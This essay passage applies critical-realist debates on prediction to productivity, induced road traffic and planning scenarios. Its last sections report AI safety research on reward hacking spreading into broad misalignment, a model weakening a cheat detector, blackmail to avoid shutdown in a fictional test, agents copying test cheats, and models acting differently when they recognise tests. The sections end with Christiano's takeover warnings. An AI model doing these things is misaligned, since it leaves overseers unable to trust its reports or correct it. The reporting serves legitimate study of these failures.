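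Harris and Moffat also found that foreign-owned plants were among the largest contributors to productivity growth after 1994. This is close to the evidence Lawson had asked for against British managers. But it only weakly supports the management explanation, because a foreign company brings its own machinery and products as well as its managers.

Output per hour across the British economy grew by about 2% a year in the decade before the financial crisis of 2008 and by about half a per cent a year in the decade after it. Unions were much weaker in both decades than in the 1970s. Lawson's account of the earlier period could still be right, because a new problem can slow growth after an old one has gone. But nobody could have used that account to predict how fast productivity would grow thirty years later.

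At most, the explanation supported a conditional forecast: if workers become less able to resist new machinery and nothing else changes, productivity will grow faster than it otherwise would. It did not establish how much faster, because "at least part of the responsibility" could mean a tenth of the gap with France or half of it. Suppose the gap was 2 percentage points a year. If workplace organisation accounted for a tenth of it, removing the problem would have raised output per hour by about 2% after ten years, which would be hard to detect among all the other changes. If it accounted for half, the gain would have been about 10%.

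### Policy without forecasts

In *Economics and Reality* Lawson recommended that economists aim at explanation rather than prediction. In his view, governments can still act without predictions, because they can change the structures that cause a problem instead of trying to steer events. A farmer who knows that the far end of the field lacks water can irrigate it without forecasting the weather. Similarly, a government that knows how a system of bargaining holds back investment can reform the system without forecasting next year's growth.

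This is a good point about one kind of forecast. Economists who can't say when the next recession will come may still know how to make banks safer. But the farmer needs to expect that irrigation will raise the yield by enough to pay for the pipes. A government also has to compare what will probably happen with and without a structural reform. Lawson's approach to policy therefore relies on conditional forecasts that give at least a rough size for the effect.

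The British case shows that identifying a mechanism gives little guidance on its own about what to do. Hodgson remarks that the explanation from workplace organisation appealed to many Marxists because it seemed to leave only two options, either to break the workers' resistance and restore profits or to replace capitalism. Sweden's experience suggests a third option, giving unions a national role and retraining workers who lose their jobs. People who agreed entirely about what was happening in British factories could still choose any of the three.

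Vromen (2004), in *Conjectural Revisionary Ontology*, doubts that Lawson can rely so heavily on his general picture of society. Lawson derives the picture partly from the observation that people mostly manage to get things done in a complicated society. Vromen replies that we could equally start from bankrupt firms, social conflict and misunderstandings. He would treat the picture as a first guess, to be developed into a theory and tested against evidence in the usual way. Critical realists may be suspicious of such tests because they don't expect mechanisms to produce regularities. But Vromen argues that if a mechanism really is crucial, its effects must show up somewhere in the data. That demand seems fair, and it would apply to policies too. If a government reforms wage bargaining to raise productivity and no comparison shows any effect, we should doubt that bargaining was a major cause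 of slow productivity growth.

Mohun and Veneziani question the starting point of contrast explanation. For Lawson, an inquiry begins when something surprises us, but what surprises people depends on what they expected, and nothing in his account ensures that they had good reasons for expecting it. A superstitious person will find different things surprising from an economist. Mohun and Veneziani turn Lawson's view of learning into an equation:

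Kₜ₊₁ − Kₜ = g(Eₜ − oₜ)

Here Kₜ is what people know at time t, Eₜ is the outcome they expect given that knowledge, and oₜ is the actual outcome. The function g gives how much they learn from the difference, and g(0) = 0, so they learn nothing when the outcome is what they expected. The equation is partly meant to tease Lawson, who thinks mathematics is rarely suited to social life, but it also brings out two problems. First, Eₜ is a forecast, so economists who never formed expectations about the future could not be surprised. Second, a successful forecast can also teach us something. When ECMWF's model predicted Sandy's strange turn more than a week ahead, meteorologists gained a reason to trust it.

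Mohun and Veneziani also argue that formal models can reveal mechanisms without forecasting anything. The American economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1969 that neighbourhoods can become segregated even if their residents would be happy in a mixed one. Each family that moves changes the mix for the neighbours it leaves behind, which may lead some of them to move too. Lawson replied that this was already familiar, since the children at his primary school always split into groups of boys and groups of girls for physical education. But Schelling showed that groups can separate even when nobody wants them to, and the school example shows only that they separate.

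Lawson's comments on the 2008 financial crisis are in tension with his position on forecasting. According to Mohun and Veneziani, he blamed economists' attachment to formal models for their inability to analyse the crisis, "let alone foresee" it. If useful forecasts are impossible in open systems, it is unfair to criticise anyone for failing to foresee a crash. He could more consistently criticise economists for failing to notice how fragile the banks had become. Saying that the banks were fragile would have been a claim about the present, and it would have been very useful to anyone deciding how much to lend.

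Morgan and Patomäki concede to the critics that contrast explanation is an approach rather than a method, and that the field of crops is unusually close to a laboratory. Unemployment and inequality are much harder to divide into comparable cases, and several theories may fit the same facts. But they argue that every kind of empirical research has these problems, and that contrast explanation at least makes researchers say exactly what they are trying to explain. This defence succeeds if the aim is to suggest hypotheses, but it does not show that economists can do without statistics when they need to know how much each cause matters.

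Morgan and Patomäki also mention a case where knowledge of structures did support a forecast. Around the time the euro was introduced, the economists Philip Arestis, Andrew Brown and Malcolm Sawyer argued on Keynesian grounds that the currency and the institutions around it were likely to be deflationary and destabilising. They could not say when or in which country trouble would start, but the euro area had a severe debt crisis about a decade after the currency was launched. One success doesn't prove much, since we would also need to count similar warnings that turned out to be wrong.

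Even so, the crisis changed few minds. Morgan and Patomäki know of no mainstream economist who became a Keynesian because of it. They cite the American psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts are very good at explaining away evidence against their views. Economists who only explain events afterwards are especially prone to this, because they leave no record of what they expected.

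## New roads and urban travel, where critical realists do predict

Lawson advised economists to explain rather than forecast, but town planners can't follow that advice. A council deciding whether to widen a motorway needs some idea of how traffic will change with and without the extra lanes. In 2004 the Norwegian planning researcher Petter Næss, himself a critical realist, argued that leading writers in the movement had left public planning without a good justification. If nobody can predict a proposal's probable effects, a planning authority has little reason to interfere with the market.

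Næss thought that planners could predict well enough for their purposes. Patomäki reports in *Praxis, Politics and the Future* that Næss defended rough, mainly qualitative predictions about a policy's effects on a population as a whole. Such a prediction gives the direction and approximate size of an effect, and the conditions for expecting it. *Do Realists Predict?* (2023) similarly argues that critical realists have no special problem with predicting events and simply give it a lower status than positivists do.

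### Where people live and how far they drive

Much of Næss's evidence comes from Copenhagen. Between June and September 2001, researchers surveyed 1,932 people in 29 residential areas about how far they travelled each day for a week. They also collected detailed travel diaries from 273 people and interviewed 17 households. In *‘New urbanism’ or metropolitan-level centralization?*, Næss used the survey to compare two possible influences on driving: the street pattern around people's homes and the distance to the city centre.

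Næss found that street pattern made no significant difference to how far people drove, after allowing for how far they lived from the centre of Copenhagen. Before that adjustment, people in neighbourhoods with a grid of streets drove an average of 86 km between Monday and Friday, compared with 153 km for everyone else. Several American studies had found a similar gap, and grids give more direct routes to local shops. But the unadjusted gap does not show that building a new suburb on a grid would cut driving by more than 40%.

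Distance to the centre mattered a great deal. The two central municipalities cover 3.4% of the region but have a third of its inhabitants and an even larger share of its jobs. People usually go to the nearest post office, but they will travel past the nearest workplace or cinema to reach a better one, so how far they travel depends mainly on how far they live from the main concentration of such places. Other mechanisms work against this. People on the outskirts make fewer optional trips because each one takes longer, while people in dense districts may use the short distances to go out more often. Nobody could have worked out from these mechanisms alone which would prevail, but surveys in Copenhagen and many other cities show that people who live further out drive more.

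These results support forecasts about districts much better than about individuals. The characteristics in Næss's final analysis, which included work trips and driving licences as well as location, accounted for only about 27% of the variation in how far people drove. One household on the outskirts may hardly drive, but across several thousand new homes such differences largely average out.

Næss (2015), in *Built environment, causality and travel*, treats regressions as evidence for or against an explanation, not as explanations in themselves. Knowing the mechanism also helps a researcher decide what to hold constant. Many studies compare suburban and inner-city residents who own the same number of cars, but living in a distant suburb is one reason people buy a second car. If suburban residents drive 10 km a day more than others, and 4 km of this is because they bought another car, a study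 that holds car ownership constant will report only 6 km. A planner who relies on that study will forecast too little traffic from a new suburb. Næss admits holding car ownership constant in several earlier studies, though most of them also estimated the indirect effect through car ownership.

### Why new lanes fill up

Road building is a harder case because the mechanism partly undoes what the road was built to achieve. Extra lanes on a congested road first make driving quicker. Some people who took the train now drive, and others drive further or make trips they would have skipped. Over the years, some take jobs further away or move to places that are now easier to reach. Næss, Andersen and colleagues (2014), in *Transport modelling in the context of the ‘predict and provide’ paradigm*, use "induced traffic" to mean traffic that would not have existed without the road, excluding cars that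 switched from another route. The new traffic slows everyone down again, until congestion discourages driving as much as the extra lanes encourage it.

A simple model shows how much we can deduce from this. Suppose that a 1% rise in traffic per lane adds a% to the time it takes to drive a kilometre, and that each 1% added to that time reduces driving by b%. Now add 1% to the length of lanes, and call the resulting rise in driving ρ%. Traffic per lane changes by (ρ − 1)%, so driving time changes by a(ρ − 1)% and driving by −ab(ρ − 1)%. This last figure must equal ρ, which gives

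ρ = ab / (1 + ab)

Economists call ρ the elasticity of traffic with respect to road space. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the elasticity is about 0.33. In the long run b is probably larger, since people need time to change their homes and jobs. If b rises to 4, the elasticity rises to 0.8.

If we know only that a and b are positive, we can predict that traffic will rise by a smaller percentage than the road space, but not how much congestion will remain. If the elasticity is 0.33, about two-thirds of the reduction in traffic per lane lasts, but if it is close to 1, hardly any does.

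### Measuring the effect in American cities

Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, estimated the elasticity for interstate highways, the American national motorway network, in 228 metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Their basic equation is

ln Q = A + ρ ln R + (other characteristics of the area) + ε

where Q is the distance people drive, R is the length of lanes, A is a constant and ε is an error term.

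Governments may build roads where they expect more traffic, so a simple comparison of cities could overstate how much traffic new roads cause. They may also build roads to help declining cities, which would lead the comparison to understate the effect. Duranton and Turner therefore used several methods. Comparing areas while allowing for population and geography gave an elasticity of 0.86, and following the same areas over time gave about 1.05.

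They also ran the analysis using only the differences in road space that they could trace to three old maps: a 1947 plan for the interstate system, the railways of 1898, and the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850. Many highways follow these routes, but the explorers could not have chosen theirs in response to the traffic of 1983. This method gave their preferred estimate, 1.03. The explorers' routes alone gave a lower figure, 0.75, though with a wide margin of error.

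With an elasticity of ρ, adding 10% to the length of lanes multiplies traffic by 1.1 to the power ρ. The table compares Duranton and Turner's estimate with the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that most earlier studies found, and with a forecast that ignores induced traffic.

| Elasticity | Change in traffic | Change in traffic per lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no induced traffic) | 0% | −9.1% |
| 0.3 | +2.9% | −6.5% |
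| 0.7 | +6.9% | −2.8% |
| 1.03 | +10.3% | +0.3% |

In 2003 the interstates of an average metropolitan area had 1,280 km of lanes and carried about 16 million vehicle-kilometres a day. Another 128 km of lanes would have added about 1.6 million vehicle-kilometres a day and left each lane as busy as before. Allowing for statistical error, traffic would have risen by between about 8% and 13%.

Duranton and Turner found that the additional traffic came from residents driving more, from trucks, and from people moving to areas with better roads, with very little coming from other roads. They also tested two further consequences of the mechanism. If new drivers replace those who leave the road, adding buses should not reduce traffic, and they found no evidence that it did. Traffic should also grow faster in areas where the lanes are unusually empty, and it did. Lawson recommended testing a mechanism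 on its other consequences, although he distrusted the kind of regression Duranton and Turner used.

Later research broadly agrees. Wen-Tai Hsu and Hongliang Zhang estimated an elasticity somewhat above one for Japanese expressways. The simple model can't produce such a figure, so new roads must sometimes do more than relieve old ones, perhaps by reaching places that had no expressway. Miquel-Àngel Garcia-López, Ilias Pasidis and Elisabet Viladecans-Marsal studied 545 European cities and also found that highway expansion did not solve congestion, but it induced considerably less traffic in cities that charged drivers to use the roads.

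### The effect of a road and the total amount of traffic

A planner could not predict total traffic from an elasticity alone, even a perfectly accurate one. In the average American area, interstate lane length grew by 12% between 1983 and 2003, while traffic grew by 105%. With an elasticity of 1.03, the new lanes account for a rise of about 13%. On this rough calculation, traffic would have grown by about 80% without them.

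Næss and Strand (2012), in *Hvilke trafikfremskrivninger er mulige?* ("Which traffic forecasts are possible?"), build their advice to planners on this difference. A forecast of a road's effect is a claim about how a mechanism tends to work. Total traffic also depends on incomes, oil prices, fuel taxes and political decisions that nobody has yet made. They therefore recommend a different method for each of three tasks:

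- For national traffic twenty or thirty years ahead, planners should describe several possible futures.
- For the effect of building a particular road, they should make a rough estimate from research on similar roads.
- For the way existing traffic will spread over a few streets, for example if two one-way streets swap directions, they can use detailed computer simulations.

Næss and Strand's rule of thumb for the second task is that 10% more road capacity in a corridor brings 3–5% more traffic in the short run and 5–10% in the long run. Before using it, a planner should ask whether the road resembles those in the research, and whether its users will care as much about saving time as the people studied did. Næss and Strand accept that the answers are matters of judgement, but think a rough estimate is much better than none.

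Scandinavian forecasters have often left out induced traffic. Næss and colleagues found in interviews that many accepted this because they used their models to decide where and when to build a road, not whether to build it. Two alternative routes would attract about the same amount of new traffic, so the error largely cancels when planners compare them, as the common influences on Lawson's strips of wheat do. It does not cancel when planners compare building the road with doing nothing, because they will expect too little traffic on the new road. They may also expect too much traffic without it, if they extend a past trend that partly resulted from road building.

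A forecast can also help make itself true. If planners predict growing traffic and the government adds lanes to accommodate it, the lanes will attract some of the predicted cars. The forecast may then look accurate even though traffic would have grown much less without the new lanes.

### What keeps the pattern stable, and what weakens it

Næss and Strand expect new lanes in congested cities to keep attracting traffic as long as people want to save time and dislike sitting in queues, and those motives change slowly. The pattern also reinforces itself, because public transport loses passengers as more people drive, and the service then gets worse. But if traffic were falling strongly across the country, Næss and Strand would expect extra lanes to attract hardly any new cars.

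Road pricing weakens the pattern without changing anyone's wish to save time. In January 2006 Stockholm began a trial charge for driving into or out of the inner city, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. It rose again when the trial ended that summer, though not quite to its old level, and fell when the charge returned in August 2007. The emptier streets did not fill up with other drivers, who would have had to pay too. The rebound in 2006, like the growth of population after a plague in Malthus's argument, is good evidence that the demand for driving had persisted during the trial.

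The effect of remote work is less clear. Americans drove about as far in 2023 as in 2019, although they did several times as much of their work at home. Other drivers may have taken the commuters' place, or people who worked at home may have driven more for other reasons. We can't infer from either explanation how much traffic a new lane would attract now, so a planner should be cautious about applying an elasticity from 1983–2003 to a city where many people have stopped commuting.

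### Whether a system can be partly closed

Critical realists disagree about how to classify this kind of pattern. Fleetwood calls a system open if its patterns are rough and closed if it shows statistical regularities, so he would have to call the American interstates a closed system if Duranton and Turner's equation holds. The effect varies in size between places and periods but rarely in direction, and neither label describes this.

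Economists including Andrew Mearman, Victoria Chick and Sheila Dow have objected to such a sharp division. Dow and Hodgson also argue that every theory leaves things out and so involves some closure. Fleetwood answers that leaving things out is different from assuming a regularity. A study of job seekers can ignore their eye colour, or set their gender aside until later, without claiming that their hours of work depend in a regular way on the wage. He is right about theories, but a planner needs to know whether the traffic itself is regular enough to forecast.

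The sociologist Jan Karlsson argued in 2011 that people can close open systems as well as open closed ones. The rule about which side of the road to drive on is an example. Swedes drove on the left until 3 September 1967, when the country switched to the right, as the government had announced well in advance. Anyone who knew the law could easily have forecast which side people would drive on that day, but a forecast based on past experience would have been wrong.

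Karlsson also distinguished external closure, which concerns a system's surroundings, from internal closure, which concerns the things inside it. On his account, a system is partly closed if it has one without the other. In a 2019 reply to Fleetwood, Næss argued that each kind of closure can be a matter of degree. He added that rough regularities reflect probabilities in the world, not just in researchers' descriptions of it.

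Fleetwood and Næss could disagree about all this and still make the same forecast for a particular road. But a scale of openness lets a planner say that the effect of swapping two one-way streets is easier to predict than that of a new motorway, which is easier to predict than national traffic in 2050. Fleetwood's definition could put all three in the same class, so Næss's is more useful for forecasting. Still, calling a system "mostly closed" doesn't tell us how long it will stay that way. Karlsson's distinction helps here because it suggests what could make the system more open. A higher fuel tax would change drivers' surroundings, for example, while a growing dislike of commuting would change the drivers themselves.

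### Scenarios for the more open cases

Where no single forecast is reliable, Patomäki recommends scenarios, which describe several futures that could follow under different conditions. In *Praxis, Politics and the Future*, he asks researchers to explain how the present situation came about and to specify the conditions under which the relevant institutions and mechanisms would continue to exist and have effects. They then carry the story forward to some later date. The story branches because each possible development opens up others, and researchers have to revise it as events unfold. Patomäki also wants them to remember that their own predictions may influence what people do.

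For road planning, Næss and Strand suggest scenarios in which national traffic grows quickly, moderately or slowly, and one in which it falls. For each, planners would state their assumptions openly and compare building the road with doing nothing. They need to repeat the comparison because new lanes fill up faster when traffic is growing everywhere, so the amount of induced traffic depends on the scenario.

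If the road is a bad investment in all four scenarios, the council can reject it without knowing which future will occur. If it is worthwhile only when traffic grows quickly, the council needs some idea of how likely fast growth is. Scenarios without probabilities don't provide one, so somebody has to make at least a rough forecast.

### Predicting the effect of something new

Planners can look up what happened after other cities widened their motorways, but they have no such record for an entirely new kind of policy. Zhao, Pham and Vincent discuss this problem for computer simulations of many interacting individuals in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026). Programmers traditionally wrote rules for the individuals, such as "buy if the price falls below a certain level". Some researchers now generate the individuals' behaviour with AI language models instead,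 and often judge the simulation by whether people find its output believable.

Zhao and colleagues object that a simulation can reproduce a social pattern without producing it the way people do. They quote the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks with logarithmic scales, which can be used to multiply numbers, though most people don't multiply that way. In their view, a model without plausible mechanisms is usually reliable only as far as researchers can check it against observed outcomes. A new intervention has no observed outcomes yet, so researchers have to judge a prediction about it by the model's mechanisms.

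This fits the success of AI weather models, which forecasters can check against many storms. A model that had learned only from Stockholm's traffic counts before 2006 would have been much less able to predict the effects of a congestion charge, because those counts contained no example of one. The city's planners used a transport model in which travellers respond to the time and cost of each trip. Jonas Eliasson and colleagues later compared its forecasts with what happened and judged them accurate enough for planners to draw the right conclusions about the charge's design.

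Besides a plausible mechanism, the planners needed estimates of how strongly travellers respond to time and cost. Researchers can get these from the choices people already make between quick, expensive trips and slow, cheap ones. Someone who knew only that a charge discourages driving could have predicted that traffic would fall, but not whether by 2% or 20%.

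## Reward hacking and what training experiments allow one to forecast

Stockholm's planners had to predict how drivers would respond to a charge that the city had never tried. AI developers face a similar problem with every new model, because they want to know how it will behave before millions of people use it and have no record of its behaviour to consult. But they know a good deal about how training works, and since 2025 they have run many experiments on reward hacking, one way in which training goes wrong.

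### How training can strengthen cheating

A language model such as Claude or GPT first learns to predict text. In a second stage, called reinforcement learning, developers set it tasks, score its attempts, and adjust the model so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely. But the score only stands in for what the developers want. If a programming task counts as solved whenever the code passes certain tests, code that passes without solving the problem scores as well as a real solution. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, defines as getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

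A simplified version of training shows how fast cheating can take over. Suppose developers keep only the attempts that pass and train the model to imitate them. Let x be the share of attempts that cheat, g the chance that a cheat passes, and h the chance that an honest attempt passes. After one round the share of cheating becomes

x′ = xg / (xg + (1 − x)h)

so each round multiplies the odds of cheating, x/(1 − x), by g/h. Suppose 1% of attempts cheat at the start, and on these hard problems cheats pass 90% of the time and honest attempts 30%. The odds then triple every round. Cheating makes up 45% of attempts after four rounds and more than 98% after eight. If better tests let only 20% of cheats through, the odds fall by a third each round and cheating dies out.

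Real training is more complicated, but it pushes in the same direction. The same mechanism strengthens cheating in one case and honest work in the other, much as mechanisation can lower or raise the rate of profit. Developers are better placed than Marx was because they can measure g and h for the cheats they know about, though they have more difficulty with cheats that nobody has noticed.

### From a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour

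Cheating on programming tests is a more serious problem if it leads a model to misbehave elsewhere. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that a narrow fault can spread to unrelated behavior. They took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a few selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending harm to people or saying that AI should rule over them. The original model never did. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

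Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The model's answers changed only when the examples showed an assistant quietly harming someone who had asked for help, so the flawed code was not enough by itself.

The effect extends beyond GPT-4o and code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes later experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports produced it in three other families of models. It also points out that these models can still refuse a plainly harmful request, so a developer who tests only for refusals could miss the problem. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment spreads broadly but affects some questions far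 more than others. The model's internal activity as it read each question before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This is encouraging for forecasters because it suggests that some of the relevant conditions can be measured in advance.

Nobody training a commercial model would deliberately feed it thousands of examples of sabotage, so Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, investigated whether the same spread could begin with reward hacking, which arises in ordinary training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, reports the study, which Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers gave a partly trained model information about ways of gaming programming tests to make sure it would try them, since training has nothing to strengthen if x is zero in the formula above.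 They then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning, choosing tasks they knew were open to cheating.

At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its results also got worse on every test of misalignment the researchers used, although the training had rewarded none of those other behaviours. For instance, it pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with people who had malicious plans. When the researchers had it work on the code for their own study, in 12% of cases it tried to weaken a tool for detecting cheating.

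They then repeated the training and changed only the instructions, adding a line to tell the model that gaming the tests was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

The researchers also tried ordinary safety training, which rewarded good behaviour in chat-style conversations. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved as an agent carrying out tasks with software tools. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the cheating.

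### A tendency held back and a tendency never acquired

These experiments come close to Bhaskar's idea of a laboratory, though the researchers do not write as critical realists or make the comparison themselves. They can start with identical copies of a model and change only one line of the instructions. Under these conditions, a tendency for cheating to spread into other misbehaviour appears reliably, and one method reliably weakens it.

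The countermeasures seem to work in different ways, though. Bhaskar distinguishes a tendency that something counteracts from one that isn't at work, like a match's tendency to light while it is still in its box. Chat-based safety training looks like a counteracting mechanism, because the model still misbehaved when given a different kind of task. Permission to cheat during training seems to have kept most of the broader tendency from forming, because misbehaviour stayed low in tests that did not include the permissive line.

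A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking rules becomes more inclined to break them in general, whereas a model with permission isn't breaking any. This also fits the finding that training a model to write flawed code for a security class is harmless. If the explanation is right, a forecaster should trust the second kind of countermeasure more, since a disposition the model never acquired can't return when its surroundings change. But a reduction of 75–90% leaves some misbehaviour unexplained, and a developer has to know which tasks allow cheating before permitting it.

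### Which training carries over

Anthropic has studied transfer more directly with a different failure, blackmail. In a fictional test, an AI agent discovers that it is about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, threatened to expose the engineer. A member of Anthropic's alignment team said that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison 2026). Since its designers meant the scenario to be striking, the rate of blackmail in it can't be used to estimate how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. The rate is more useful for comparing different kinds of training.

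In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first considered three possible causes: the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour had spread from training in other skills, or the safety training had left a gap and the model fell back on what it had learned from text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. They chose the third, partly because behaviour improved as reinforcement learning went on, and partly because the model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This is Bhaskar's procedure of reasoning back to possible causes and eliminating some of them. The evidence against the second possibility is weaker than that against the first, because the reinforcement learning they ran for this comparison used tasks aimed at harmlessness and so could not show what programming tasks might have done.

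They then compared several remedies using three fictional scenarios that tested for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for crimes. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

| Further training | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
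| The same approach with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice in the last row contained one twenty-eighth as much text as the data in the row above, and was much less like the tests, because a human faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The model trained on this advice also did better than the others on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. The rate was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

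Documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also helped, reducing the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories were not about blackmail. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the two models equally safe.

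These results support the conditional forecast that training that teaches reasons will carry over better than training that only shows the right action. The forecast has limits even at Anthropic. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues admit that they can't fully explain why their methods work, which limits how well they can predict what the methods will do in new settings. They also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack on tasks that encourage it, so success against blackmail isn't evidence that developers have solved the problem in MacDiarmid's study.

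### The same model in different company

A model's behaviour in use also depends on its surroundings. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent that passed the faulty test by breaking these rules counted as cheating.

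When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that work passing the tests would count as accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not receive it. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too.

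The models differed a great deal in how often they cheated, though for the three below the direction was the same:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

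Vaid offers two compatible explanations. The word "accepted" may act as permission, or the record may supply a method that works. Changing the label but not the code separates the two. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so permission mattered, but most agents still copied. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. This suggests that catching a cheat isn't enough to prevent more cheating if other agents can still read it.

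Warnings from honest agents worked better, provided they came early. In teams of agents whose record had no labels, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The habit of cheating did not always last. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, yet all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. These agents had fixed weights, so nothing they saw changed the model itself. That probably explains why the effect could vanish completely, whereas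 the misbehaviour in MacDiarmid's study came from training and persisted.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results show that cheating can spread quickly, but they don't show how often a first cheat will occur in a company's own teams of agents.

### From the experiment to the next model

Bhaskar's closure conditions concern a system's parts, its surroundings and how the parts combine. Each is hard to meet when a developer uses an experiment to forecast how a future model will behave. A new model has a different inner structure, so a rate measured on an earlier model may not apply to it. Vaid's table illustrates this. Even the ranking of companies isn't dependable, since Vaid found that a Claude model never copied cheats but cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied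 them far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Developers can forecast some features of a new model from scaling laws, which are regularities linking its average error to the size of the training run. There is no agreed account of the mechanism behind these regularities. Developers have no equally dependable way to forecast the rate of misbehaviour. As with new roads, they may be able to predict the direction of an effect much better than its size.

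The surroundings change too, because people use models for tasks that no tester thought of. Some failures are also too rare to show up in a test. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of finding nothing, but a million tasks in use will produce about 100 failures. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of 84 cases, but a model with a true cheating rate of 3.5% in that experiment would still have a one in twenty chance of the same result.

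The behaviour of a group doesn't follow from that of its members by a fixed rule. A forecast based only on the fact that 7% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheat when working alone would have badly underestimated how many cheat in a team where they can see that a cheat has been accepted.

A further difficulty has no equivalent in weather forecasting. Hurricanes do not behave differently when a meteorologist is watching, but models may. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports a warning from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that models can recognise tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. If a model misbehaves at a rate m when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does, and it recognises a share q of tests, developers will measure a rate of

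r = (1 − q)m

If m is 10% and q is 80%, they measure a rate of 2%. If the next model recognises 95% of tests but is otherwise no better, they measure 0.5% and may conclude that their safety training is working.

Researchers have ways of reducing this problem. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have read about it. Other researchers examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it does or writes. Lindsey reports that this work is becoming more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Developers might learn the true value of m from a model's internal activity, though they would have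 to trust that they were interpreting that activity correctly.

The experiments therefore support modest forecasts quite well. If developers train the next model on tasks with flawed grading and the model finds the flaws, it will probably learn to exploit them, and other misbehaviour may follow unless the developers take precautions. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The experiments of 2025 gave readers reason to expect incidents of this kind, but not to predict how many there would be or what the targets would be.

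### Christiano's three-year warning

Christiano has used the same mechanism to support a much larger forecast. He leads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems with goals of their own would decide what happens on Earth, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as a single citizen would be to stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he called the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would lower it by slowing development.

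A few days later, Patel (2026) interviewed Christiano in *Paul Christiano*. Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He also gave about a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, developers would build superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano admitted that few people share his view that developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now.

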